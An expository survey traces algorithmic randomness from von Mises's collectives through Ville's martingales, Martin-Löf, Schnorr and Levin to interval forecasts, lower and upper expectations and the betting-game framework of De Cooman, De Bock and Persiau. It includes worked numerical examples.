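# Algorithmic randomness for interval probabilities: lower expectations, betting games and the work of De Cooman and coauthors

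## Random sequences with exact probabilities, 1919 to 1973

Algorithmic randomness is a branch of mathematics between probability theory and the theory of computation. Its central question is when a single infinite sequence of outcomes, such as an endless record of coin tosses written as 0s and 1s, counts as random for a given probability. Mathematicians worked out the main answers between 1919 and 1973, always for exact probabilities such as 1/2. Gert de Cooman, Jasper De Bock and Floris Persiau, who worked on the subject together at Ghent University, built on those answers. Their research began when de Cooman and De Bock (2017), in *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise*, allowed the probability to be an interval.

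Ordinary probability theory does not distinguish random sequences from non-random ones, because it gives every sequence of fair tosses of the same length the same probability. *Floris Persiau's PhD thesis on imprecise probabilities in algorithmic randomness* (2025) contrasts 0101010..., which does not look random at all, with 10001011..., which looks more random. But a string can look irregular and still follow a simple rule. Vitányi's *Randomness* gives the example 01000110110000010100111001, which is the list 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on, written without gaps. A fair coin produces this string with probability 1/2^26, about one in 67 million, the same as the probability of twenty-six 0s in a row.

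A *path* is an infinite sequence of outcomes whose randomness is in question. A *situation* is the finite sequence of outcomes observed so far, so every path passes through infinitely many situations, starting with the empty sequence.

### Frequencies that no rule can shift

In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should study random sequences, much as geometry studies lines and planes. He called these sequences collectives and required them to meet two conditions, which Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen state for coin tosses in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*. First, the proportion of 1s among the first N outcomes must converge to some number p as N grows. Second, it must converge to the same p in every infinite subsequence picked out by a *selection rule*, which decides whether to include the next outcome using only the earlier outcomes. Van Lambalgen,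 in *Roots of Randomness*, describes the combination as global regularity with local irregularity.

The path 010101... has a limiting frequency of 1/2, but selecting every second outcome gives 1111..., where the frequency is 1. Anyone who bet on 1 at only those tosses would win every time. Von Mises took it as a fact of experience, confirmed by gamblers and insurance companies, that no such system works against real chance, and he compared this principle to the energy principle in physics. He also had a logical reason to start from sequences. As Vitányi explains, a frequentist can say only that the frequency after 1,000 tosses will *probably* be close to p, which makes the definition of probability circular.

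The second condition is impossible to meet without some limit on the rules. For any path there exists, in the abstract, a function that depends only on earlier outcomes and returns "include" exactly when the next outcome on the path is a 1, so it picks only 1s. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Vienna, showed in 1936 and 1937 that collectives exist for every p between 0 and 1 as long as the family of rules is countable, meaning that one can arrange the rules in a list. For each rule on the list, a coin with probability p has probability zero of producing a path on which that rule shifts the frequency, and countably many events of probability zero together still have probability zero.

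That left open which list of selection rules to use. In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed the rules that an algorithm can carry out. Persiau, De Bock and De Cooman, in *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (2022), call the resulting notion Church randomness, or weak Church randomness when the rules may depend on the position in the path but not on the outcomes seen so far.

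No algorithm can print a Church-random path outcome by outcome, because the algorithm would supply a rule that picks exactly the 1s. Von Mises wanted this property. He had rejected earlier proposals by Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper, which in effect allowed only rules such as "take every toss that comes right after three 1s", because it is easy to write an algorithm whose output keeps the right frequencies under all such rules. D. G. Champernowne's decimal sequence 123456789101112... has a similar defect, since anybody can calculate the next digit even though every block of digits occurs with the right frequency.

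### Ville's objection and the martingale

Jean Ville, a French student who was in Vienna when Wald and Popper presented their ideas in 1935, found a more serious gap. He announced it in 1936 and published it in full in his 1939 book. For any countable family of rules, some collective with limiting frequency 1/2 has at least as many 1s as 0s in every initial stretch. A fair coin has probability zero of producing such a sequence, because its running frequency keeps crossing 1/2.

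Wald's own way of building collectives shows how this comes about, as Bienvenu and colleagues point out. Given n rules, the construction determines before each outcome which of them would include it, and files the outcome under that subset of rules, one of 2^n possible subsets. The outcomes filed under each subset alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each rule therefore selects a combination of alternating subsequences, so the frequency of 1s among the outcomes it selects is 1/2. But each subsequence starts with a 1, so no initial segment of the full sequence has more 0s than 1s. To cover an infinite list of rules, the construction adds new rules one at a time, at widely spaced intervals.

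Von Mises accepted the theorem and saw no reason to change his definition. Wald complained that critics who had once faulted collectives for excluding some sequences now faulted them for excluding too few. Both had a point if only frequencies matter, but their position conflicts with the principle that no gambling system works. Consider a Church-random path of Ville's kind and the lead that the 1s have over the 0s. If this lead kept returning to some lowest level, a computable rule could select only the outcomes that follow those returns, and all of them would be 1s. So the lead must grow without limit. A gambler who stakes one unit on 1 at every toss never falls below her starting capital, and her capital eventually exceeds any given sum. Her success doesn't show up in the frequencies because her gain, divided by the number of tosses, still shrinks to zero.

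Ville's remedy was to let the gambler vary her stakes. She starts with capital 1 and, at every toss, bets some fraction of what she has, between none and all of it, on 1 or on 0 at even odds. Write m(s) for her capital in situation s, and s0 and s1 for the situation s followed by a 0 or a 1. Even odds then mean that

m(s) = ½ · [m(s0) + m(s1)].

Ville called a function with this property a *martingale*. It stays non-negative if she never bets more than she has. He proved that for any set of paths that has probability zero under fair coin tosses, there is a non-negative martingale that grows without bound on every path in the set.

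The proof builds on betting strategies for strings of finite length. Let E be a set that contains a fraction ε of all strings of length N. In each situation s, let the capital be the share of length-N continuations of s that are in E, divided by ε. At every step, this capital equals the average of its two possible next values. It starts at 1 and reaches 1/ε on every string in E. For example, if E contains only the string of ten 1s, then ε is 1/1,024 and the strategy is to stake everything on 1 ten times in a row. A gambler can also split her starting capital among countably many strategies, and her total grows without bound whenever the capital in one of them does. A single martingale can therefore exclude every sequence that a whole list of selection rules excludes, and others as well.

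### What an algorithm can approximate

Ville's theorem cannot define randomness by itself. Any single path has probability zero, so some martingale makes unbounded gains on it, namely the one whose bets match the path from start to finish. Unrestricted selection rules caused the same problem for Wald, and the solution is again to allow only strategies that an algorithm can handle. There are two useful ways to make this restriction exact.

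A *process* assigns a number to every situation. One example is the capital of Sceptic, the usual name for the player who bets against the stated probabilities. The player who states them, and so offers the bets, is usually called Forecaster. A process F is *computable* if there is an algorithm which, given a situation s and a whole number N, returns a fraction within 2^(−N) of F(s). It is *lower semicomputable* if there is an algorithm which, given s, produces a non-decreasing sequence of fractions that converges to F(s). These fractions approach F(s) from below, but the algorithm need not give a bound on the remaining error at any stage.

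A lower semicomputable number need not be computable. An example is the sum of 2^(−n) over every program n that eventually stops, where all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Anyone can approach this sum from below by running more programs for longer and adding a term each time one stops. But no algorithm can tell in general whether a program that is still running will stop later, so none can compute how close the running total is to the full sum. A process F is computable exactly when both F and −F are lower semicomputable. There are only countably many processes of each kind, because there are only countably many algorithms.

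### Martin-Löf's tests

Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms had become the standard foundation of probability, did the most to revive the subject in the 1960s. He measured the complexity of a finite string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish student who spent 1964–65 with him in Moscow, initially considered calling a path random if the complexity of its first n outcomes always stays within a constant of n. He found that no path has this property, because on every path the complexity repeatedly dips below n by more than any constant allows.

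Martin-Löf then turned to measure theory. The set of all paths that begin with a given situation of length n has probability 2^(−n) under a fair coin. He called a set A of paths *effectively null* if there is an algorithm which, given any positive fraction ε, lists situations such that every path in A begins with at least one of them and their probabilities add up to at most ε. A path is *Martin-Löf random* if it belongs to no effectively null set. The path 010101... is not Martin-Löf random, because for any ε the algorithm can list a single initial stretch of it that is long enough to have probability at most ε.

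The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* compares effectively null sets to significance tests in statistics. A statistician rejects a hypothesis at the 1% level when the data fall in a region that has probability at most 1% under the hypothesis. An effectively null set is covered by such a region at every level, so a path in the set leads to rejection at every level.

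Because there are only countably many algorithms, the paths that escape every effectively null set have probability one. In 1966 Martin-Löf proved the stronger result that one effectively null set contains all the others. To cover it with total probability ε, one covers the first effectively null set in a list with probability ε/2, the second with ε/4, and so on. A single universal test therefore suffices to define randomness. A Martin-Löf random path must obey, among other laws, the law of large numbers and the law of the iterated logarithm, which Ville's path violates.

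### Schnorr, Levin and three grades of randomness

Claus-Peter Schnorr, a German logician, reintroduced betting to the study of randomness around 1970. He knew Martin-Löf's ideas from lecture notes and had never read Ville's book. He proved that a path is Martin-Löf random exactly when no lower semicomputable non-negative martingale grows without bound on it. He also showed that this still holds if Sceptic may throw money away, so that m(s) need only be *at least* the average of m(s0) and m(s1). Such a process is called a *supermartingale*, and one that starts at 1 and never goes negative is a *test supermartingale*.

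Tests and betting strategies can be converted into each other. Suppose a path lies in an effectively null set, and let U_n be the cover whose total probability is at most 2^(−n). For each n ≥ 1, Sceptic buys a ticket that pays 1 if the path enters U_n. At fair prices this ticket costs at most 2^(−n), so all the tickets together cost at most 1. The path lies in every U_n, so every ticket eventually pays and her capital grows without bound. The strategy is lower semicomputable because an algorithm lists the situations in U_n one by one, and the price of a ticket can only rise as the list grows. In the other direction, a gambler who starts with capital 1 and bets at fair odds has probability at most 2^(−n) of ever reaching 2^n, so the paths on which she reaches 2^n for every n form an effectively null set.

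Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, reached the same notion by another route. In a survey with Alexander Zvonkin (1970) he studied *semimeasures*, which are functions q with q(s) at least as large as q(s0) + q(s1). We can read q(s) as the probability that a machine with a built-in source of random bits prints a string beginning with s. The two sides can differ because the machine may stall. Dividing q(s) by the probability p(s) that a coin produces s gives a supermartingale for that coin, and all non-negative supermartingales with initial capital 1 arise in this way. Levin proved that some lower semicomputable semimeasure r is as large as any other up to a constant factor. So a path is Martin-Löf random for a computable p exactly when the ratio r(s)/p(s) stays bounded along it. By 1973 both Levin and Schnorr had also made Martin-Löf's first idea work. They changed the definition of complexity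 so that lengthening a program can only extend its output, and the random paths are then those whose first n outcomes have complexity within a constant of n. The main reason for thinking that the notion is natural is that incompressibility, unpredictability and the passing of all effective tests pick out the same paths.

Schnorr himself was dissatisfied with lower semicomputable strategies, because Sceptic may never know how much money she has. He saw no good reason to demand approximations from below but not from above, so he studied computable strategies. A path is *computably random* if no computable non-negative martingale grows without bound on it. Schnorr also thought that an increase in capital should be noticeable, and he did not want to count growth so slow and irregular that no algorithm can predict when the next gain will come. A path is *Schnorr random* if no computable non-negative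 martingale exceeds any computable, non-decreasing, unbounded benchmark h(n) infinitely often along the path. In terms of tests, this corresponds to covers whose total probability is exactly ε, not merely below it.

| Notion | Strategies Sceptic may use | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf randomness | lower semicomputable | capital grows without bound |
| Computable randomness | computable | capital grows without bound |
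| Schnorr randomness | computable | capital passes a computable growing benchmark infinitely often |

Every Martin-Löf random path is computably random, and every computably random path is Schnorr random, because each step down the table takes options away from Sceptic. Neither converse is true. Schnorr found a computably random path that is not Martin-Löf random, and much later Yongge Wang found a Schnorr random path that is not computably random.

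Von Mises's idea that randomness is a kind of stability has since been partly vindicated, although Ville's objection was fatal to selection rules. Francesca Zaffora Blando's *Randomness and Invariance* (2022) recounts that Schnorr also characterised his own notion by frequencies that stay the same under transformations of the path. These transformations are computable, preserve probabilities and are more general than selection rules. For example, swapping 0 and 1 at every second place turns fair tosses into fair tosses, but turns 010101... into 000000.... Persiau and Zaffora Blando proved results of this kind for several of the standard notions and a broad class of probability measures in *Randomness and invariance*, published in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* in January 2026. On their account, a random path is one that keeps certain minimal properties, such as having a limiting frequency,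 under all the transformations.

### Forecasts that depend on the past

So far, every toss has used the same fair coin. The general theory replaces it with a *precise forecasting system* φ, a rule that assigns to every situation s a single probability φ(s) that the next outcome is 1. Persiau describes this as tossing a series of possibly unfair coins, where the outcomes so far determine which coin comes next. Each such system determines a unique probability measure on the set of all paths, and each probability measure comes from at least one system. The system contains slightly more information than its measure, because it also includes forecasts for situations that have probability zero.

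The betting picture carries over with one change. De Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, treat the forecast as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the next outcome is 1. A *gamble* f pays Sceptic f(1) or f(0), possibly a negative amount, and she can have it when its expected value under the forecast p = φ(s), which is p·f(1) + (1−p)·f(0), is not above zero. Her capital M is therefore a supermartingale for φ when

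φ(s)·M(s1) + (1 − φ(s))·M(s0) ≤ M(s) in every situation s.

The three definitions in the table apply word for word for any computable φ if this inequality replaces Ville's equation. A strategy is often easiest to describe by the factors by which it multiplies Sceptic's capital, in which case the expected factor must be at most 1.

Suppose Forecaster always says 1/2 but the coin lands 1 with probability 0.55. Sceptic stakes a tenth of her capital on 1 each time, multiplying it by 1.1 after a 1 and by 0.9 after a 0. This bet is fair under the forecast, since ½·1.1 + ½·0.9 = 1. In 2,000 tosses she can expect about 1,100 ones and 900 zeros, which would multiply her capital by 1.1^1100 × 0.9^900, or about 22,000. This is a typical figure, but the result varies widely. With 22 fewer ones, about one standard deviation, the factor would be about 270, and with 22 more it would be about 1.85 million.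 In the long run her capital grows by a factor of about e^0.005 per toss, so it eventually stays above the computable benchmark e^(0.004n), and the path is not even Schnorr random for the forecast 1/2.

If the coin had been fair, the same bets would typically have left her with 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. She could not have made them against a Forecaster who said 0.55, because the expected factor would then be 0.55·1.1 + 0.45·0.9 = 1.01, which is above 1. She would have to shrink both factors by 1%, and after 2,000 tosses of the biased coin she would typically hold about 0.00005. Smaller errors in the forecast take longer to detect. Against a coin with bias 0.51, the best constant stake is 2% of her capital, and she needs about 50,000 tosses to reach the same 22,000.

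Some paths are not random for any single probability that Forecaster could name and keep to. Consider the precise forecasting system that gives 0.4 at odd places and 0.6 at even places. Like every forecasting system, it has paths that are random for it, and on such a path the frequency of 1s is 0.4 at the odd places, 0.6 at the even places and 1/2 overall. Sceptic can still beat the constant forecast 1/2 by staking a fifth of her capital on 0 at odd places and on 1 at even places. She is right about 60% of the time, and after 1,000 tosses she typically has more than 500 million times her starting capital. Every other constant probability p also fails. If p is below 0.6, she can profitably bet on 1 at the even places, and if p is 0.6 or more, she can profitably bet on 0 at the odd places. De Cooman and De Bock start from the fact that a path can be random for a changing precise forecast and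 for no constant one.

The overall frequency converges in that example, but it need not. Suppose the forecast is 0.4 for the first ten tosses, 0.6 for the next hundred, 0.4 for the next thousand, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the one before. On a path that is random for this system, the running frequency of 1s keeps swinging between about 0.42 and 0.58. Such a path fails von Mises's first condition, that the overall frequency converges, even though a short, precise rule gives its probabilities.

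## Interval probabilities, from unstable frequencies to betting prices, 1982 to 2016

A running frequency that keeps swinging between 0.42 and 0.58 can be explained in two ways. The probability of a 1 may change from toss to toss, as in the block example that gave these numbers, or the source may stay the same and have no exact probability. Terrence Fine, an electrical engineer at Cornell University, explored the second explanation with students and colleagues for more than two decades. In his view, an interval such as [0.42, 0.58] can describe a physical source in the way that 1/2 describes a fair coin. Other researchers arrived at intervals by asking at what prices a person would buy and sell bets. De Cooman and De Bock took their mathematics from the betting account, but they offer their work as the beginnings of an answer to questions about frequencies and objective chance.

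### Frequencies that never settle

Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, gave each event a lower and an upper probability. When two events cannot both happen, the lower probability that one of them happens is at least the sum of their lower probabilities, and the upper probability is at most the sum of their upper probabilities, whereas ordinary probabilities add exactly. Walley and Fine then defined independent repetitions of an experiment that has only lower and upper probabilities, and found that such repetitions favour unstable frequencies. On their account, an interval shows up in the data as frequencies that keep fluctuating however long the record becomes.

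They also showed how to estimate the interval. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes the method, which estimates an event's lower probability after n trials by its smallest running frequency between trial k(n) and trial n. Because k(n) grows without bound, the erratic early frequencies drop out. If the trials from k(n) to n include a full swing, this estimate is about 0.42 on the block path, and the largest running frequency over those trials is about 0.58.

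Walley and Fine proved a counterpart of Bernoulli's theorem, the oldest law of large numbers, for this estimate. For any margin of error, the lower probability that the estimate misses by more than the margin becomes negligible compared with the lower probability that it does not. This is weaker than the usual theorem because the *upper* probability of a miss can stay high. One should not expect more, because a fair coin's probability of heads lies inside [0.4, 0.6], yet its smallest recent frequency of heads settles at 0.5 rather than 0.4.

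Kumar and Fine (1985), in *Stationary Lower Probabilities and Unstable Averages*, gave a reason to go beyond ordinary probability. A process is stationary if a shift in time does not change its probabilities. Under a stationary probability measure, averages over time converge with probability one whenever they stay bounded, and a running frequency is bounded because it lies between 0 and 1. So no ordinary probability measure can describe a stationary source whose frequencies never settle. The block example is consistent with this result only because its probabilities depend on the position in the path.

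Fierens and Fine (2001) recount in *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures* that the group's earlier papers on stationary models with swinging frequencies led to *undominated* lower probabilities, meaning that no ordinary probability is at least as large for every event. They found these somewhat pathological and returned to sets of ordinary probability measures, taking the smallest and largest probability the set gives each event as its lower and upper probability.

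### Swings that selection rules cannot remove

On the block path, a simple selection rule removes the instability. The rule selects only the places in blocks where the forecast is 0.6, and the frequency of 1s in the resulting subsequence converges to 0.6. A critic can therefore say that the path has well-defined probabilities and combines two sources.

Papamarcou and Fine (1991), in *Unstable Collectives and Envelopes of Probability Measures*, looked for sequences that cannot be treated this way. They borrowed von Mises's idea of independence, which requires every selection rule to preserve certain long-run properties of a sequence. They proved that an independent sequence can still have unstable frequencies, and that such sequences support models with a set of probability measures. The same upper probability then describes the whole sequence and the selected subsequences. Because the definition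 concerns only frequencies, it is open to Ville's objection to von Mises, that a gambler who varies her stakes may still win.

In a 2001 paper, Fierens and Fine asked what a *finite* record from an imprecise source should look like. They described the source by a whole set of measures M and denied that any single measure was true, whereas statisticians who work with such a set often assume that one of its members is true but unknown. The frequencies in a typical record should then repeatedly come close to every measure in M, and to no others, and switch between them at times that follow no simple pattern.

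Such switches take a long time because the number of 0s in a record can never fall. If the frequency of 1s rises from 0.4 after n tosses to 0.6 after n' tosses, the number of 0s goes from 0.6n to 0.4n', so n' must be at least 1.5n. After 400 ones in 1,000 tosses, the quickest way to reach 0.6 is 500 ones in a row, which gives 900 ones in 1,500 tosses. The frequency can therefore move from one end of [0.4, 0.6] to the other at most 17 times between the thousandth toss and the millionth. Observers of real sources will see few swings, and Fierens and Fine warned that over very long periods a source ages or changes.

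They generated artificial records by choosing the target measures and switching times at random, subject to this constraint, and filling the gaps with independent draws. They also used real data, the 5.5 million vowels in about 12,000 online job postings from December 2000. They divided the vowels into twenty blocks of 250,000, grouped them into three classes (a with u, i with o, and e alone) and tracked the running frequencies in each block from the thousandth vowel onwards. The ranges for the first nine blocks overlapped substantially with those for blocks 11 to 19, but did not coincide.

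This is weak evidence for an imprecise source. Fierens and Fine required that such data have no fairly simple explanation, but they had not yet compared their model with a conventional one. A stable source would also produce part of the spread. If a class of vowels has probability 0.3 and the draws are independent, the standard deviation of its frequency after 1,000 draws is about 0.014, and the frequencies in nine such records typically span about 0.04.

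Fierens and Fine later called these models *chaotic probability*. A 2003 abstract from ISIPTA, the main conference series on imprecise probability, presents them as models of stable physical sources with highly irregular behaviour, not of anybody's beliefs. Walley and Fine had studied overall frequencies that diverge. In 2009 Fierens, Leandro Rêgo and Fine instead studied subsequences whose frequencies differ from that of the whole sequence, as Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) explain in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*. The path whose forecasts alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 has such subsequences. A stable overall frequency therefore does not rule out an interval, although a short precise rule describes this path better than an interval does.

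I. I. Gorban makes the most direct empirical claim in a 2017 book, which presents experiments in which frequencies fail to stabilise even over very long observation periods. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, take these experiments as a reason to stop assuming that frequencies converge. They admit that no finite record can refute convergence. Any finite string of outcomes can be continued so that its frequencies converge or so that they diverge. They therefore see a choice between two idealisations, convergence for phenomena that look stable and divergence for those that do not.

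### From a sequence to a set of probabilities and back

Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson kept von Mises's starting point, a single infinite sequence, and dropped his condition that frequencies converge. They work instead with *cluster points*, the values to which the running frequencies come arbitrarily close infinitely often. Every sequence has at least one. Victor Ivanenko and his collaborators had already proposed the set of cluster points as the statistical description of a sequence. If there are only finitely many possible outcomes, each cluster point is an ordinary probability distribution, so a sequence with unstable frequencies has a set of distributions.

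This set fixes a lower and an upper value for every gamble. One such gamble pays 3 on a 1 and −2 on a 0. If r is the running frequency of 1s, its average payoff is 3r − 2(1 − r) = 5r − 2. On the block path r swings between about 0.42 and 0.58, so the average payoff swings between about 0.09 and 0.91. Someone who buys the gamble for 0.09 at every toss will not lose in the long run, and neither will someone who sells it for 0.91 at every toss. At any price in between, the buyer and the seller are each behind infinitely often.

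Fröhlich and colleagues treat conditional probability similarly. They count how often A happens among the trials on which B happens, and take the lowest and highest values that this frequency approaches as the lower and upper probabilities of A given B. When the lower probability of B is above zero, this agrees with the *generalised Bayes rule*, which applies the ordinary definition of conditional probability to every measure in the set and keeps the smallest and largest results.

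They also proved a converse. For any finite number of outcomes and any upper expectation that obeys the coherence rules given below, some sequence has exactly that upper expectation. They construct the sequence by steering its frequencies along the boundary of the set of probabilities. The frequencies can follow this curve more and more accurately because one more outcome after n trials changes them by at most 1/n. With two outcomes and the interval [0.4, 0.6], one can write 1s until their frequency reaches 0.6, then 0s until it falls to 0.4, and repeat this forever.

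That path does not look random. Its outcomes come in ever longer runs, so a gambler who always bets that the last outcome will repeat gets rich even if she pays 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 when she is right. Fröhlich and colleagues do not claim that the path is random, because they set aside von Mises's second condition, which concerns selection rules. Papamarcou and Fine's theorem is stronger here, because the upper probability stays the same under selection, but it covers only probabilities of events, while the newer result covers all gambles. Neither theorem shows whether a gambler who can change her stakes would win at the prices the interval sets, which requires a theory of such prices.

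### Walley's prices and Shafer and Vovk's game

Bruno de Finetti, the founder of the subjective theory, defined a person's probability as a fair price, at which the person is willing both to buy and to sell a bet. Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* allowed the two prices to differ. *Imprecise probability trees* (De Cooman and Hermans, 2008) states Walley's theory in terms of the gambles a person accepts. A rational person rejects every gamble that can lose and cannot win, accepts every gamble that cannot lose, and accepts any sum and any non-negative multiple of gambles she already accepts. Her *lower prevision* of a gamble is the highest price at which she will buy it, and her *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which she will sell it. De Cooman and his coauthors usually call these lower and upper expectations.

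One of their examples is an urn of red, green and blue balls. A person will bet on each colour at rates up to 1/4 and makes no other commitments. Her three lower probabilities add up to 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 represents what she does not know. The lower expectation of any gamble is 3/4 times its average over the colours plus 1/4 times its worst payoff. If she will not bet on any colour, the lower expectation is the worst payoff, and her model is vacuous.

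Shafer and Vovk's 2001 theory starts from a game and does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Reality chooses outcomes one after another, and before each choice Sceptic picks one of the bets the rules allow. The *upper price* of a reward that depends on Reality's choices is the smallest starting capital with which Sceptic can guarantee ending with at least that reward, whatever Reality does. Shafer and Vovk link prices to the world through Cournot's principle, according to which an event with a very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen.

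De Cooman and Hermans proved that Walley's theory and Shafer and Vovk's give the same numbers when there is a fixed limit on the number of moves. They gave beliefs of Walley's kind to Forecaster, a third player whom Shafer and Vovk sometimes use to set the available bets. Sceptic can take the other side of any gamble he accepts, so her gain is his loss. Sceptic's lower prices then equal Forecaster's lower previsions. For endless games, Shafer and Vovk's implicit rules are stronger than Walley's, and their lower prices can be higher.

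### Which gambles an interval offers

Suppose that Forecaster announces the interval forecast [p, q] for the next outcome X, which is 0 or 1. A ticket pays 1 if X = 1 and nothing otherwise. Forecaster commits himself to buying any quantity of tickets at any price a up to p, and to selling any quantity at any price b from q upwards. If Sceptic sells him α tickets at price a and buys β tickets from him at price b, her gain is

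f(X) = α(a − X) + β(X − b), with α ≥ 0, β ≥ 0, a ≤ p and b ≥ q.

De Cooman and De Bock describe all these gambles by the condition that none has a positive expected value under any probability in [p, q]. For any r in this interval, the expected value of f under r is α(a − r) + β(r − b), which is at most zero because a ≤ p ≤ r ≤ q ≤ b.

Conversely, take any gamble f whose expected value r·f(1) + (1 − r)·f(0) is at most zero for every r in [p, q]. Suppose first that f pays more on a 1, and let β = f(1) − f(0). Then f(X) = β(X − b) with b = −f(0)/β, and the condition at r = q is equivalent to b ≥ q. Sceptic therefore gets f by buying β tickets at price b. If f pays more on a 0, the same calculation at r = p shows that she gets f by selling f(0) − f(1) tickets at a price no higher than p. If f pays the same on both outcomes, that amount is zero or negative, and she can lose any amount by buying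 a ticket at a high price and selling one at a low price.

Sceptic can therefore choose exactly those gambles that are unfavourable or fair to her under every probability in the interval. When the interval contains a single probability, this is the rule for precise forecasts. When the forecast is the vacuous [0,1], she can choose only gambles that never pay her anything. Widening the interval leaves her fewer gambles.

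### Lower and upper expectation

The lower expectation L(f) and upper expectation U(f) of a gamble are its smallest and largest expected values over the interval. Because r·f(1) + (1 − r)·f(0) changes in a straight line as r grows, its extreme values lie at the ends of the interval. Hence

L(f) = p·f(1) + (1 − p)·f(0) if f(1) ≥ f(0), and q·f(1) + (1 − q)·f(0) otherwise,

and U(f) is the same formula with p and q exchanged. Sceptic can have f exactly when U(f) ≤ 0. The two quantities determine each other, since U(f) = −L(−f): Forecaster's selling price for a gamble is the negative of his buying price for the opposite gamble.

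If the forecast is [0.4, 0.6] and the gamble f pays 3 on a 1 and −2 on a 0, the expected value of f under r is 5r − 2, so L(f) = 0 and U(f) = 1. Forecaster will pay at most 0 for f and will sell it for no less than 1. Sceptic cannot take f for free, but she can take f − 1, which pays 2 on a 1 and −3 on a 0, the same as buying five tickets at 0.6. She can also take −f, which pays −3 on a 1 and 2 on a 0, the same as selling five tickets at 0.4.

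Ordinary expectations add up, but lower expectations need not. The gambles f and −f sum to a gamble that always pays 0, whose lower expectation is 0, but L(f) + L(−f) = 0 + (−1) = −1. The worst case for f is r = 0.4, and the worst case for −f is r = 0.6. Forecaster allows for both worst cases if he prices the gambles separately, but he need not allow for either if he prices them together, because their sum pays 0 whatever the outcome. When two gambles have the same worst case, their lower expectations add up. If g is one ticket on a 1, then L(g) = 0.4, and f + g pays 4 on a 1 and −2 on a 0, with lower expectation 0.4·4 − 0.6·2 = 0.4, which equals L(f) + L(g).

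De Cooman and De Bock list the properties that remain as five coherence rules, in which c is a constant.

| Rule | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | L(f) ≥ the smallest payoff of f | U(f) ≤ the largest payoff of f |
| Scaling, for c ≥ 0 | L(cf) = c·L(f) | U(cf) = c·U(f) |
| Sums | L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g) | U(f + g) ≤ U(f) + U(g) |
| Adding a constant | L(f + c) = L(f) + c | U(f + c) = U(f) + c |
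| Monotonicity, for f ≤ g | L(f) ≤ L(g) | U(f) ≤ U(g) |

The first three rules for L imply the others, as De Cooman, De Bock and Lopatatzidis show in *A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014, journal version 2016). For instance, the rules on bounds and sums give L(f + c) ≥ L(f) + c. Applying this inequality to f + c and −c gives L(f) ≥ L(f + c) − c, so L(f + c) = L(f) + c, which is the rule for constants. The rule on sums also implies that L(f) never exceeds U(f), because 0 = L(f − f) ≥ L(f) + L(−f) = L(f) − U(f).

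Forecaster loses money if his prices break the rules. If he offers to buy a ticket on a 1 for 0.6 and a ticket on a 0 for 0.6, he pays 1.2 for a pair that is certainly worth 1, since one ticket will pay 1 and the other nothing. Conversely, any L that obeys the first three rules is the smallest expected value over some credal set, which is an interval of probabilities when there are two outcomes. The lowest long-run averages in the work of Fröhlich and colleagues obey the same rules. The frequency account and the betting account therefore have the same mathematics, although the numbers are long-run averages in the first and prices in the second.

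### A tree of interval forecasts

To cover a whole path instead of making one forecast, Forecaster attaches an interval φ(s) to every situation s. De Cooman and Hermans call the result an *imprecise probability tree*. When there are only two outcomes, de Cooman and De Bock call φ a *forecasting system*. Forecaster has to fix all his intervals in advance, including those for situations that Reality may never reach.

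Sceptic's capital M starts at M(□), where □ is the empty situation before the first outcome. In situation s she chooses an available gamble, so the change in her capital must have an upper expectation of at most zero. By the rule for constants, this is the same as saying that the upper expectation of her next capital is at most her present capital. With φ(s) = [p, q], M is a *supermartingale* for φ if both

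p·M(s1) + (1 − p)·M(s0) ≤ M(s) and q·M(s1) + (1 − q)·M(s0) ≤ M(s)

hold in every situation s. The two ends of the interval suffice, because the left-hand side is a straight-line function of the probability. If the two ends coincide, the two inequalities become the single condition for precise forecasts.

Sceptic can still build a test supermartingale by multiplying her capital in each situation by a non-negative factor, one for a 1 and one for a 0, provided that the upper expectation of the factor is at most 1 in every situation. If her capital in situation s is M(s), her gain is M(s) × (factor − 1), so the upper expectation of her gain is at most zero. De Cooman and De Bock call the rule that assigns the factors a *supermartingale multiplier*.

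Sceptic used the factors 1.1 and 0.9 to expose a coin of bias 0.55 under the forecast 1/2. If Forecaster says [0.4, 0.6] instead, these factors are not allowed, because their upper expectation is 0.6·1.1 + 0.4·0.9 = 1.02, which is more than 1. To keep the factor 1.1 for a 1, Sceptic must accept 0.85 for a 0, since 0.6·1.1 + 0.4·0.85 = 1. She then loses about 2% of her capital per toss on the coin with bias 0.55. She should not profit from this coin, since 0.55 lies inside the interval. Against a coin with bias 0.7, the same factors make her capital grow by about 1.8% per toss, and after 1,000 tosses she typically has about 63 million times what she started with.

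### Prices for whole paths

Forecaster's intervals concern one outcome at a time. They also imply prices for gambles on the entire path, such as a bet that the frequency of 1s will converge. For a bounded gamble g on paths, the *global upper expectation* is

U_φ(g) = the infimum of M(□) over all supermartingales M for φ with lim inf M(ω) ≥ g(ω) on every path ω.

Here lim inf M(ω) is the lowest level to which Sceptic's capital keeps returning along ω. So U_φ(g) is the infimum of the starting capitals from which she can secure at least g in the long run on every path. The global lower expectation is L_φ(g) = −U_φ(−g). De Cooman and colleagues call these the Shafer-Vovk-Ville formulas, after Shafer and Vovk, who originated them, and Ville, whose martingale idea they use. They show that the formulas satisfy the same coherence rules as the local expectations.

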